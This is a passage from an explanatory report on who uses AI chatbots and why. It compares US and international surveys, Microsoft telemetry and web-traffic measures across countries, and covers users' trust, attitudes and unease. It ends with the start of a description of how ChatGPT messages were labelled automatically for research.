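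| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks, from 1 to 7 | 0.10 lower |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements, from 1 to 7 | 0.04 lower |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks, from 1 to 7 | 0.05 lower |
| 1,006 online participants | Preference for AI over a person for ten tasks | 0.12 lower for tasks that seem to need human qualities; 0.08 higher for others |

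The effects are modest. In the study of 1,006 US adults, someone who got ten more of the 25 questions right scored one point lower on a seven-point scale. Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that can tell whether a joke is funny seems to have a sense of humour, unless one knows that it has learned patterns from many jokes. People who got fewer questions right did find AI more magical. They also thought it less capable and feared it more, so their interest didn't come from a higher opinion of what AI can do. But the sense of magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the effect in that study.

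The title of the publisher's summary, the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), goes beyond most of this evidence. Only the 401 online workers were asked about past use, and only one of the five kinds of tool in that study included chatbots. Careless answers could also have produced part of the result. The average participant scored about 1.8 out of 5 for use, while someone clicking at random would average 3 and do badly on the test, and so would look like a frequent user who knew little about AI. In the study with 26 tasks, the pattern remained after the researchers removed 72 people who had skipped or failed checks or admitted to answering at random, but that study measured preferences rather than past use.

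The two sets of results can both be right. Having heard a lot about chatbots is different from knowing how they work, and people who use chatbots will naturally hear more about them. The kind of task also matters, because people who knew more about AI were keener than others to use it when a task didn't seem to need human qualities. Searching for information, the most common use in the Pew survey, is probably closer to those tasks than to judging jokes.

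If a sense of magic attracts some people to chatbots, it is a likely source of novelty effects, because it should fade as they learn how chatbots work. Tully and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time, so whether it fades is unknown.

### Why people don't use chatbots

In the Pew survey, non-users most often cited lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots. Not knowing how to use one was a major reason for 29% and a minor reason for another 26%. Only 3% called worry about being judged a major reason.

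Some of the people who said they weren't interested may never have heard of chatbots. If none of the 13% of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots use one, they make up about a quarter of non-users. Among people aged 65 and over, the proportion is close to 40%.

Most non-users don't expect to start using chatbots soon. Two in five said they were not at all likely to use one in the next 12 months, and only 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. If that 21% all started and no current users stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%.

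Savoldi and colleagues divided their 373 non-users into two groups. About 60% had chosen not to use chatbots, out of preference or because they saw no use for them, and the other 40% hadn't known that chatbots existed or didn't know how to use them. Of those who lacked knowledge or skills, 70% said that help with understanding and using chatbots might change their minds. Only 13% of them had no interest in ever using one, compared with 32% of those who had chosen not to. Both groups wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability.

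Some people would like to use chatbots but struggle to start. For *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Americans aged 20 to 67 who never used chatbots or did so only once every couple of months. Many described learning new technology as slow, painful and impossible to do alone. One said that "no one wanted to help me". Another had heard about ChatGPT from a younger sister, who promised to teach her, but they had never got round to it.

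The researchers also surveyed 230 people online, of whom 136 were non-users by the same definition. When asked to choose their three most important tasks, non-users were more than four times as likely as regular users to choose physical ones, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Chatbots can't do physical tasks such as lifting a parent out of bed, so some people really don't need one. But the interviewees also struggled with insurance policies, immigration rules and personal finance, and one wanted help scheduling groups of pupils from two school years. Chatbots can at least attempt to help with all of these, so some people who see no use for a chatbot may not know what it can do.

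This study probably makes non-users look more willing to use chatbots than they are. People who agree to be interviewed about chatbots are unlikely to be the most hostile to them, and the survey used Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of American workers on such sites have never used a chatbot. The Pew figures are a better guide to how many people are uninterested, and the interviews help explain why some people say they are.

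Believing that a chatbot is useful isn't enough to make people use it. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers, and among those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it for that task in the next two weeks. The researchers then told a random group how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. These workers changed their own estimates and still held the new ones two weeks later, but they used ChatGPT no more than the others did. Among workers who weren't using ChatGPT despite expecting it to save them that much time, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. The stated need for training may partly reflect reluctance, since ChatGPT takes no special skill to try, and workers who had already tried it mentioned training less often.

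These results come from ChatGPT's first year. Humlum said in PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption* that the inequalities could narrow or widen as more workers adopted the tools and firms reorganised around them. Employers' rules in particular may have changed a great deal since then.

### Whether users are still enthusiasts

Most American chatbot users are no longer technology enthusiasts. Only 37% of the users in the Pew survey were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, while 46% were somewhat confident and 16% had little or no confidence. People in their 30s and 40s used chatbots less than younger adults in 2024 but have almost caught up. People aged 50 and over make up about three in ten users, and two in five lower-income adults use chatbots.

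People who use chatbots every day are a narrower group than occasional users. They are more likely to be men and to be under 50, and about half of Asian adults use chatbots daily, compared with a quarter or less of other racial and ethnic groups. In these ways, daily users still resemble Rogers's early adopters more than occasional users do. But some may use chatbots daily because of their jobs. The Danish results show that use can vary widely between occupations, and someone whose job consists of writing and looking things up has more reason to use a chatbot every day than an equally curious bus driver.

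## Differences between countries

In 2024, Americans were about twice as likely as people in five other countries to use generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. Within a year, the other five had caught up. The figures come from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, which asks about 2,000 people in each country the same questions every year. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2026) repeated the survey in August and September 2026 for *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, adding Australia, Finland and Norway. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives the American figure for 2026.

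| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly use, average of the original six countries | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Weekly use, US | 31% | 36% | 49% |
| Weekly use, average of the other five | 15% | 34% | 51% |
| Daily use, average of the original six | 7% | 16% | 28% |

The row for the other five countries is calculated on the assumption that each country counts equally in the six-country average. For 2024, the calculation is (6 × 18 − 31) / 5, or about 15%.

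The polling company YouGov runs the survey with online panels of volunteers, and the researchers disregard differences of two points or less. By that standard, Americans are level with the others in 2026. The Reuters Institute warns that such panels contain too many educated and politically active people, so the true levels are probably lower. The rise is more reliable because the only change to the sampling was a quota for education in 2026, which should have lowered that year's figure if it had any effect.

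Daily users made up 39% of weekly users in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. As in NORC's American surveys, daily use grew faster than overall use, which again suggests that curiosity is not the only reason people use chatbots. Use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, is at an earlier stage. Simon reports that across the nine countries, 14% of people had used an agent for a real task in the past week and 13% had tried one just to experiment.

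Official statistics give lower figures. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in a three-month period in 2025. The Reuters Institute found about the same share in a single week, which suggests that its volunteers use AI more than other people do, although the two surveys covered different countries. CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD* reports that 41.1% of employed people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used generative AI in 2025, compared with 36.7% of unemployed people. The small gap suggests that employers aren't the main reason people use it, though unemployed people are younger on average and some use chatbots to apply for jobs.

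People in different countries can understand the same survey question differently. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so the polling company Gallup now names tools familiar in each country.

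The AI products available also vary between countries. In 2025, 29% of respondents in France, where Google had not yet introduced its AI summaries, had seen an AI-written answer to a search in the past week, compared with 61% in the United States and 70% in Argentina. Counting those summaries as AI use would have understated French people's interest in AI.

### Turning activity into a national rate

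Microsoft estimates AI use in 147 economies from telemetry, the records its software automatically sends back about how people use their devices. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company's report, defines a user as someone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft adjusts the records for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. The measure covers selected websites and apps but not AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

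A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the adjustments.

1. Microsoft's records show that 30% of computer users in a country opened an AI tool.
2. Of the working-age population, 70% are online. If everyone online behaves like the computer users, the national rate is 0.70 × 30%, or 21%.
3. Suppose instead that half of those online have only a phone, and that they are half as likely to use AI. The rate is then 0.70 × (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15%), or about 16%.

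Microsoft has little direct information about people who own only a phone, and they are most common in poorer countries.

Microsoft reported that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The US was 21st with 33.0%. These results appeared in a September 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9 and in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

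Microsoft's figures are probably too low, at least for some countries. The world has roughly 5.3 billion people of working age, so Microsoft's rate of 18.8% implies about a billion users of all generative AI products combined. OpenAI announced that same summer that it alone had more than a billion active users. OpenAI's total includes children, pensioners and people counted twice, which explains some of the discrepancy, but for both figures to be right, this group would have to outnumber everyone who uses only a rival product. Microsoft's American figure looks low too. It put the working-age rate at 31.3% for the first quarter of 2026, while about 56% of adults under 65 said they used chatbots in Pew's survey that February.

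The two kinds of measure also rank countries differently. Microsoft placed France well ahead of the US at the end of 2025, but in the Reuters Institute's survey in summer 2025, only Argentina had a higher rate than the US. The US's 21st place in Microsoft's ranking is therefore weak evidence that Americans use AI less than the French.

In *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), the OECD.AI team used estimates from the web traffic company Similarweb of how many different people visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each month. After removing people who visited more than one of the three, the team divided each country's number by its population. The average across 37 countries rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026, and Singapore's figure rose from 36% to 63%.

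This count leaves out people who use only the apps. The rate is also a share of the whole population, including children, which lowers it in countries with many children. If 40% of people aged 15 and over use chatbots and nobody younger does, the rate is 34% where under-15s are 15% of the population and 28% where they are 30%.

The OECD.AI team compared their rates with the other two measures and found a correlation of 0.78 with Microsoft's and 0.63 with Eurostat's, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Squaring these correlations shows that the OECD.AI rates can account for 61% of the variation in Microsoft's measure and 40% of the variation in Eurostat's. The measures roughly agree on which countries use AI most, but a difference of a few places in a ranking means little.

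A third method compares a country's share of use with its share of people. In its Economic Index, Anthropic divides each country's share of the world's Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use per person. Similarweb's figures for each country's share of visits to generative AI websites in 2025, published by the AI news site Aigazine, can serve as an example.

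1. The US had 16.46% of visits and has about 4% of the world's working-age people. Its index is 16.46 / 4, or about 4.1.
2. India had 9.01% of visits and has about 19% of the people. Its index is 9.01 / 19, or about 0.47.

Americans made nearly nine times as many visits per working-age person as Indians did. But the index depends on both how many users a country has and how many visits each one makes. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, the share of Americans using AI was only 1.8 times the world average. If both numbers are right, American users make more than twice as many visits each as the average user. Alternatively, Microsoft's figures may miss many American users.

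An index based on one product also depends on who uses that product. According to the OECD.AI team, Claude users tend to visit sites for programmers and professionals, such as GitHub and LinkedIn. In 2025, much of the public in the six countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute had never heard of Claude. A country's high score may therefore reflect a large software industry more than wide public use.

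### Income and its exceptions

Richer countries generally use more AI. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between national income and Microsoft's measure of AI use. In the second quarter of 2026, the rate was 28.8% in what Microsoft calls the Global North (mostly rich countries) and 16.2% in the Global South.

Part of this gap comes from internet access, because a national rate is the share of people online multiplied by the rate of use among them. Suppose 95% of people in a rich country are online and 35% of those use AI, while in a poor country 40% are online and 30% of those use it. The national rates are 33% and 12%, although the rates among people online are similar. If 95% of people in the poor country were online and 30% of them still used AI, its national rate would be 28.5%. Misra and colleagues found considerable use among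 people online in lower-income countries, which they take as a sign of unmet demand. They may overestimate that demand, because the first people to get online in a poor country tend to be young, urban and well educated, and those who follow may be less interested.

Subscription prices probably explain as little of the difference in chatbot use between countries as they do of the gap between income groups in the US. The cost of a phone and mobile data matters more, and its effect is already reflected in lower internet access.

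Age alone should work in the opposite direction, giving poorer countries higher rates because their populations are younger. In the 37 countries, the OECD.AI team found that over half of people aged 25 to 34 used chatbots in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. The effect could be large. If Pew's American rates for each age group applied in two countries, the overall rate would be 57% in a young country (where 35% of adults are under 30 and 7% are 65 or over) and 46% in an old one (where the shares are 15% and 28%). This assumes that people aged 30 to 49 make up 40% of adults in the young country and 30% in the old one.

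Older people are catching up, however. Between February 2024 and February 2026, the share of chatbot visitors who were 35 or over rose from 38% to 48%, so the number of older visitors grew faster than the number of younger ones. This suggests that chatbots don't appeal mainly to enthusiasts, because growth should then have slowed once it reached older people.

Differences between men and women don't follow national income either. In South Korea, men's rate was nearly double women's, and men were also well ahead in Germany and Italy. Women were ahead in Singapore, Ireland and Finland, but also in Colombia and Mexico.

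Japan is a rich country, but only 24.7% of its working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, below the average for the Global North. Japan's large elderly population doesn't explain the low figure, because Microsoft's figure excludes everyone over 64. Low awareness doesn't seem to explain it either, since Futurism reports from an earlier Pew survey that roughly half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India. The Japanese also aren't especially hostile to AI. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, people in Japan and Argentina were more optimistic about it than people in the other four countries surveyed.

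Language is a possible explanation for differences between countries. South Korea, Thailand and Japan had the largest gains in AI use in early 2026, and Microsoft attributed this partly to better support for Asian languages, according to *17.8% of the world used AI in Q1 2026*. Japan's rate in the Similarweb data had more than doubled during 2025. The timing fits, but other changes in those months could also explain the growth, and Türkiye's rate also more than doubled. The language explanation would be stronger if use had grown less in countries whose languages chatbots already handled well.

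### Government promotion and public attitudes

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits the success of the Emirates, Singapore, Norway, Ireland, France and Spain to early investment in digital infrastructure and skills, and to governments using AI themselves. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* argues that training programmes in the Emirates, including an AI summer camp that has run for seven years, made people familiar with AI before chatbots arrived. It reports trust in AI at about 67% there and 32% in the US.

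This is a list of successful countries and what their governments did. To test the idea, researchers would also need to look at governments that spent heavily on AI training and saw little result. The Emirates and Singapore are small, rich and urban, with good internet access, so they would probably rank high even without a campaign. Microsoft sells software to governments, which gives it a reason to favour this explanation. AI is central to Saudi Arabia's development plan, and the country rose from 30th to 25th place in one quarter, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it.

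Attitudes are a poor guide to which countries use AI most. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) finds the most optimism in Southeast Asia and more scepticism in Europe and North America. Yet Thailand's usage rate in Microsoft's data is 13.4%, while France, Norway and Ireland are close to 50%. In a poll that Google published, 69% of Indians were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 33% of Americans. Chatbot use rose by similar amounts in both countries over the previous year, by 14 percentage points in India and 11 in the US. In Mexico, where people were as excited as in India, it rose by 23 points.

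Attitudes are also difficult to measure. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. But *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled. Feelings may have changed in the year between the surveys, but the questions also differed. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern. Gallup asked about each feeling separately, because people in its test interviews objected to choosing between hope and worry. Someone who is usually happy about AI but worried about jobs can therefore report both feelings. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026)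 notes that worry was high in Western countries, some of which are among the heaviest users.

Trust in chatbots better predicts their use for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey of news audiences, found that use of chatbots for news was higher in countries where more people trusted them for it. Some of that link would exist even if people in every country were equally trusting by nature, because users trust chatbot news more than non-users do. Of the 10% who used chatbots for news, 44% trusted the news they gave, compared with 17% of everyone else. If 20% of a country used them and trust within each group stayed the same, overall trust would be 22% instead of 20%. People may also come to trust a chatbot by using it.

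Older media habits probably also matter. Chatbot use for news grew mainly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through online platforms. It doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not rise in the US, the UK, France or Germany, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). France had no growth in news use even though its general use of AI is high. People seem to take up chatbots for tasks where chatbots fit their existing habits. Rogers's account of how innovations spread explains this pattern better than a general enthusiasm for AI does.

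### Faster growth and a wider gap

Use can grow proportionally faster in poorer countries even as the gap with richer countries widens in percentage points. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the rate of use reported by Microsoft rose from 15.4% to 16.2% in the Global South and from 27.5% to 28.8% in the Global North.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Gain in points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
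| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% | 1.3 | 4.7% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% | 0.8 | 5.2% |
| Gap | 12.1 points | 12.6 points | 0.5 | |

The South grew slightly faster in proportion, but from a lower base, so each per cent of growth added fewer percentage points. To match the North's gain of 1.3 points and keep the gap from widening, the South would have had to grow by 8.4%. If both continued at the second quarter's pace for another year, the North would reach 34.6% and the South 19.8%, a gap of nearly 15 points. The gap can't widen forever, because the North will eventually have no non-users left.

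The two growth rates are so close that rounding could reverse their order, but a gap can also widen when the country with the lower rate grows clearly faster. Thailand's rate rose from 12.4% to 13.4%, growth of 8%, and the American rate rose from 31.3% to 33.0%, growth of 5%, but the gap between them widened from 18.9 to 19.6 points.

The difference between percentage points and proportions helps to reconcile reports that seem to conflict. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* says that adoption grew nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South, probably counting percentage points. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found faster proportional growth in low-income countries. Proportional growth is the better sign of whether a product is catching on, but it doesn't show who is going without it as well as the gap in points does.

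### People the measures miss

China is the largest gap in the data. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not officially available there, so counting visits to their sites would miss nearly everyone who uses a Chinese chatbot. Using Microsoft's broader measure, Misra and colleagues could see use jump after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model. But coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Undercounting China could make a world average several percentage points too low.

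VPNs distort country-level usage figures by routing a person's internet traffic through another country. Someone in China who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Singapore may show up in Singapore's figures instead of China's. This matters most for small countries that host many servers, where a modest number of foreign visitors can raise the rate noticeably.

Surveys avoid these problems but can exaggerate use in poorer countries if they recruit people online. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 66% of people worldwide regularly and intentionally use AI. The podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook, citing what appears to be the same survey, gives rates of 92% for India and Nigeria and says that advanced economies have lower rates. This reverses the ranking in Microsoft's data. The 92% for India probably describes educated people with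 internet access. For it to describe the whole country, at least 92% of Indians would have to be online. When the Pew Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample in India face to face in 2025, only 14% had heard a lot about AI.

An even smaller survey has the same problem. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026), 93% of the 330 Saudis who filled in an online form in the summer of 2025 used generative AI. The researchers had shared the link openly and let participants pass it on. About two thirds of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 35% were students without a job. A year later, Microsoft ranked Saudi Arabia four places below the US, which puts the Saudi rate at 33% or less. Even if Microsoft missed half of all Saudi users, the true rate would be well below 93%.

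## What users think of the tools they use

Chatbots are now common in the United States, but many Americans are wary of AI. In February 2026, when about half of adults used chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 40% expected it to be bad. Another 31% expected equal amounts of good and harm, and the rest weren't sure. People were a little more hopeful about their own lives, with 23% expecting AI to be good for them and 31% expecting it to be bad. But 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

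Public opinion of AI was still negative in the autumn. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes a new index that combines six questions about AI into a score from 0 to 100. The October score, from an online poll of more than 7,300 adults, was 41.8. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones on only one of the six subjects, economic growth. On jobs, negative answers led by 30 percentage points.

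"Attitudes to AI" can mean opinions about whether a chatbot helps the person using it, whether its answers deserve trust, or whether AI will be good for society. The same person may answer these questions differently. For example, someone may find a chatbot useful and still think AI will be bad for society.

### Using AI and expecting harm from it

Some young adults use chatbots while expecting AI to harm society. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and 48% expected AI to be bad for society. These shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of young adults, or about a fifth of young users, must belong to both groups. The figures for all adults don't prove any such overlap, because the 49% who used chatbots and the 40% who expected harm could be entirely different people. Adding the shares in the same way does show that at least 12% of all adults use chatbots and think AI is advancing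 too quickly.

NORC measured the overlap directly in November 2025, by comparing people's opinions with how often they used AI for personal activities.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust in AI's information | AI will make society better | AI will make society worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 50% | 47% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 30% | 63% |
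| Never | 38% | 20% | 19% | 65% |

About 30% of adults used AI and also expected it to make society worse, which is nearly half of everyone who used it. This total comes from multiplying each user group's share of adults by the share of that group who held this view, then adding the results for daily, weekly and occasional users. Daily users contributed 0.21 × 31%, or 6.5% of adults. About 55% of the people who expected AI to make society worse used it themselves, compared with 80% of those who expected it to make society better.

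However, only 12% of pessimists used AI daily, compared with 38% of optimists. Daily users mostly think well of AI, so the gap between use and approval is clearest among occasional users. They were about as pessimistic about society as people who never used AI, yet nearly three times as likely to trust information from AI.

NORC found more positive and more negative opinions than Pew did, partly because it didn't offer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure" as answers. The age patterns also differed. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most negative about AI's effect on society. In NORC's, 52% of them expected AI to make society worse, which was close to the average, compared with 64% of people aged 30 to 44. Young adults used AI the most, but they weren't more hopeful than everyone else in either survey.

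Frequent users are more hopeful about AI than other people, but young adults, the age group with the most users, are not. They may have other reasons to worry, such as finding a first job. Berkowitz mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. Pew's survey shows a similar gap between use and optimism among women, who were almost as likely as men to use chatbots but half as likely to expect AI to be good for society (11%, compared with 22% of men).

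### What users say chatbots do for them

Users are much more positive about what chatbots do for them personally. In Pew's survey, 61% of users said that chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said that chatbots hurt it. The shares among all adults were lower, at 30% and 5%, because half of adults don't use chatbots.

| Effect on users' own | Helps | Neither | Hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 61% | 29% | 9% |
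| Knowledge of what is going on | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Creativity | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Happiness | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| Relationships | 13% | 72% | 15% |

People seem to value chatbots more for getting things done than for pleasure. Only 11% of users said they enjoyed chatbots a great deal, 25% said a fair amount, and a quarter said not much or not at all. Enjoyment is low for a product whose appeal was supposed to be its novelty, although people can be curious about something without enjoying it.

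In Rainie and Anderson's May 2026 survey, users also reported more benefit than harm. AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, according to 52%, while 5% said it had made their motivation worse. For writing, the figures were 49% and 6%. These are beliefs, and people can be wrong about how much time a tool saves them or how much it improves their work. But even mistaken beliefs can help explain why people keep using chatbots.

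Users are less positive about AI's effect on other people. Among users, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. Yet 55% of all adults weren't confident that people in general would keep the ability to think critically. The second question was about the future and included non-users, which explains some of the difference. Still, someone who believes they use a chatbot sensibly has no reason to give it up, even if they expect others to use it badly.

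### Trust in the answers

Only 5% of adults told NORC that they had a lot of trust in the information AI provides, while 45% had some, 31% not much and 19% none. NORC's figure of 80% trust among daily users combines "some" with "a lot". Even if everyone with a lot of trust used AI daily, they would make up only about a quarter of daily users.

Trust rises with use, which NORC takes as a sign that the two reinforce each other. This is plausible, but a single survey can't show it, because the same pattern could appear even if use had no effect on trust. For example, 50 out of 100 people might trust AI from the start, with nobody ever changing their mind. If 40 of the trusting people and 10 of the others became daily chatbot users, and the rest never used one, then 80% of users and 20% of non-users would trust AI.

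Now suppose trust didn't affect who started using AI. Only 20 of the 100 people trusted it at first, 10 of them future users and 10 not, and another 30 users came to trust it through experience. Again, 80% of users and 20% of non-users would trust AI. Overall trust would have stayed at 50% if trust led to use, but risen from 20% to 50% if use led to trust. An earlier measurement would help distinguish the two, but NORC didn't ask about trust before November 2025.

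Trust and use may be linked even if neither explanation is right. Graduates and people with higher incomes trust AI more and also use it more, perhaps because of the work they do. People who got bad answers may also have stopped using chatbots, which would raise average trust among the remaining users even if no one became more trusting. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the same people about trust and use several times.

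Trust isn't a requirement for use, since a fifth of daily users had little or none. Two thirds of users told Rainie and Anderson that they compared a chatbot's answers with other kinds of source, and 46% compared several chatbots with each other. An answer that needs checking can still be useful if it saves time overall.

### Unease among users

People who benefit from chatbots often feel uneasy about using them. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users said they felt lazy or felt they were taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time when they used chatbots. Also, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. The same share sometimes felt they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated.

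Some of this unease is indirect evidence that chatbots are useful, because a chatbot that saved no effort wouldn't make people feel lazy. Dependence is harder to interpret, since people can come to rely on a chatbot because it helps them or out of habit.

A larger survey suggests that people who worry about dependence on AI tend to depend on it less. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, and 56% worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. Only about a fifth of the worried said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of everyone else. Overall, roughly a quarter of Americans expected such disruption. Anthropic concludes that dependence is mostly a fear about the future. Rainie and Anderson's result casts doubt on this, since 39% of users described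 something that was already happening to them, though those users answered a different question half a year later.

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries. Hope and alarm tended to exist within the same person. A lawyer in Israel, for example, saved time by using AI to review contracts but was afraid of losing the ability to read without it. Claude users who agree to talk to an AI interviewer are hardly typical of the public, but their worries resemble those in the surveys.

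### Enthusiasts and the public

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues compared the public with an extreme group, people who build AI, by asking American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered in August 2026. Both groups said when they thought AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

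The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but differed on what it would do next and how much it helped them at work.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (workers only) | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

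The public's coolness towards AI therefore doesn't seem to come from underestimating today's chatbots. The two groups also reason similarly about jobs, as people in both who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues' results suggest that people can use a chatbot for what it does now without sharing its makers' expectations of what will follow.

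The comparison has some weaknesses. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which leaves out people who don't use the internet. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff didn't have a "don't know" option. If a fifth of the public had answered "don't know" to the question about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% would be 31% of everyone asked. Staff also have a professional and often a financial interest in AI's success, so they are a poor sample of enthusiasts in general.

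The public and AI insiders seem to differ more in their feelings about AI than in their judgements of its present abilities. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, discussed the contrast between the public's apprehension and insiders' optimism with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. The difference is "night and day", according to the interview summary.

In Anthropic's survey, about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. Nearly two thirds of them said they took up new technology early, either to experiment or as soon as they could see what it might do, compared with 30% of the public. They worried less about every harm the survey listed and were less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. But they were about as likely as everyone else to support government involvement in AI (74%, compared with 71%).

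### Usefulness or pressure

Enthusiasm can explain much of the heaviest use but not the spread of chatbots to half of American adults. Even if all of the 30% who call themselves early adopters used chatbots, they would make up only about three fifths of the 49% who reported using them in Pew's survey. This is a rough comparison between two surveys, and the real share is probably smaller because some early adopters probably don't use chatbots.

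Nearly half of users expect AI to make society worse, and a quarter of chatbot users don't much enjoy the tools, so an explanation based only on enthusiasm leaves out many people. The pessimism is weaker evidence of this, because someone can love new technology and still fear its effects on society.

People might use chatbots because they find them useful or because they feel they have to. Anthropic found that nearly half of Americans wanted no AI in their own jobs, even for research and data analysis, which were among the tasks they thought it did best. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. A worker who feels watched might use a chatbot every day and truthfully report that it speeds up the work, but still dislike it.

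Employers can't be the whole explanation, however. Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without jobs had used a large language model in the past week. Among ChatGPT users, 55% used it only for personal reasons and 6% only for business. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI daily at work were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use it at all. This suggests that fear of being replaced by someone who uses AI isn't a common reason for using it. But as with trust, using AI may have calmed people who started out worried.

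Many users also choose between products, as one would expect if they cared how well a chatbot worked. Half of those in Rainie and Anderson's survey had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly, and about three in five had used at least two in the past week. Some of them may have used more than one because different devices and apps come with different default chatbots.

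## What people ask chatbots to do

Users' messages show more directly than surveys what people use chatbots for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyses messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard University. Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

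### Labelling messages that nobody reads

Because no researcher read the messages, software labelled them in roughly these steps:

1. It drew conversations at random and picked one message from each.
2. It removed names and other identifying details.
3. It gave a language model the message, up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, and written definitions of the possible labels.
4. The model chose labels for several questions, such as whether the message was for paid work, which of 24 topics it was about, and what kind of reply the user wanted.

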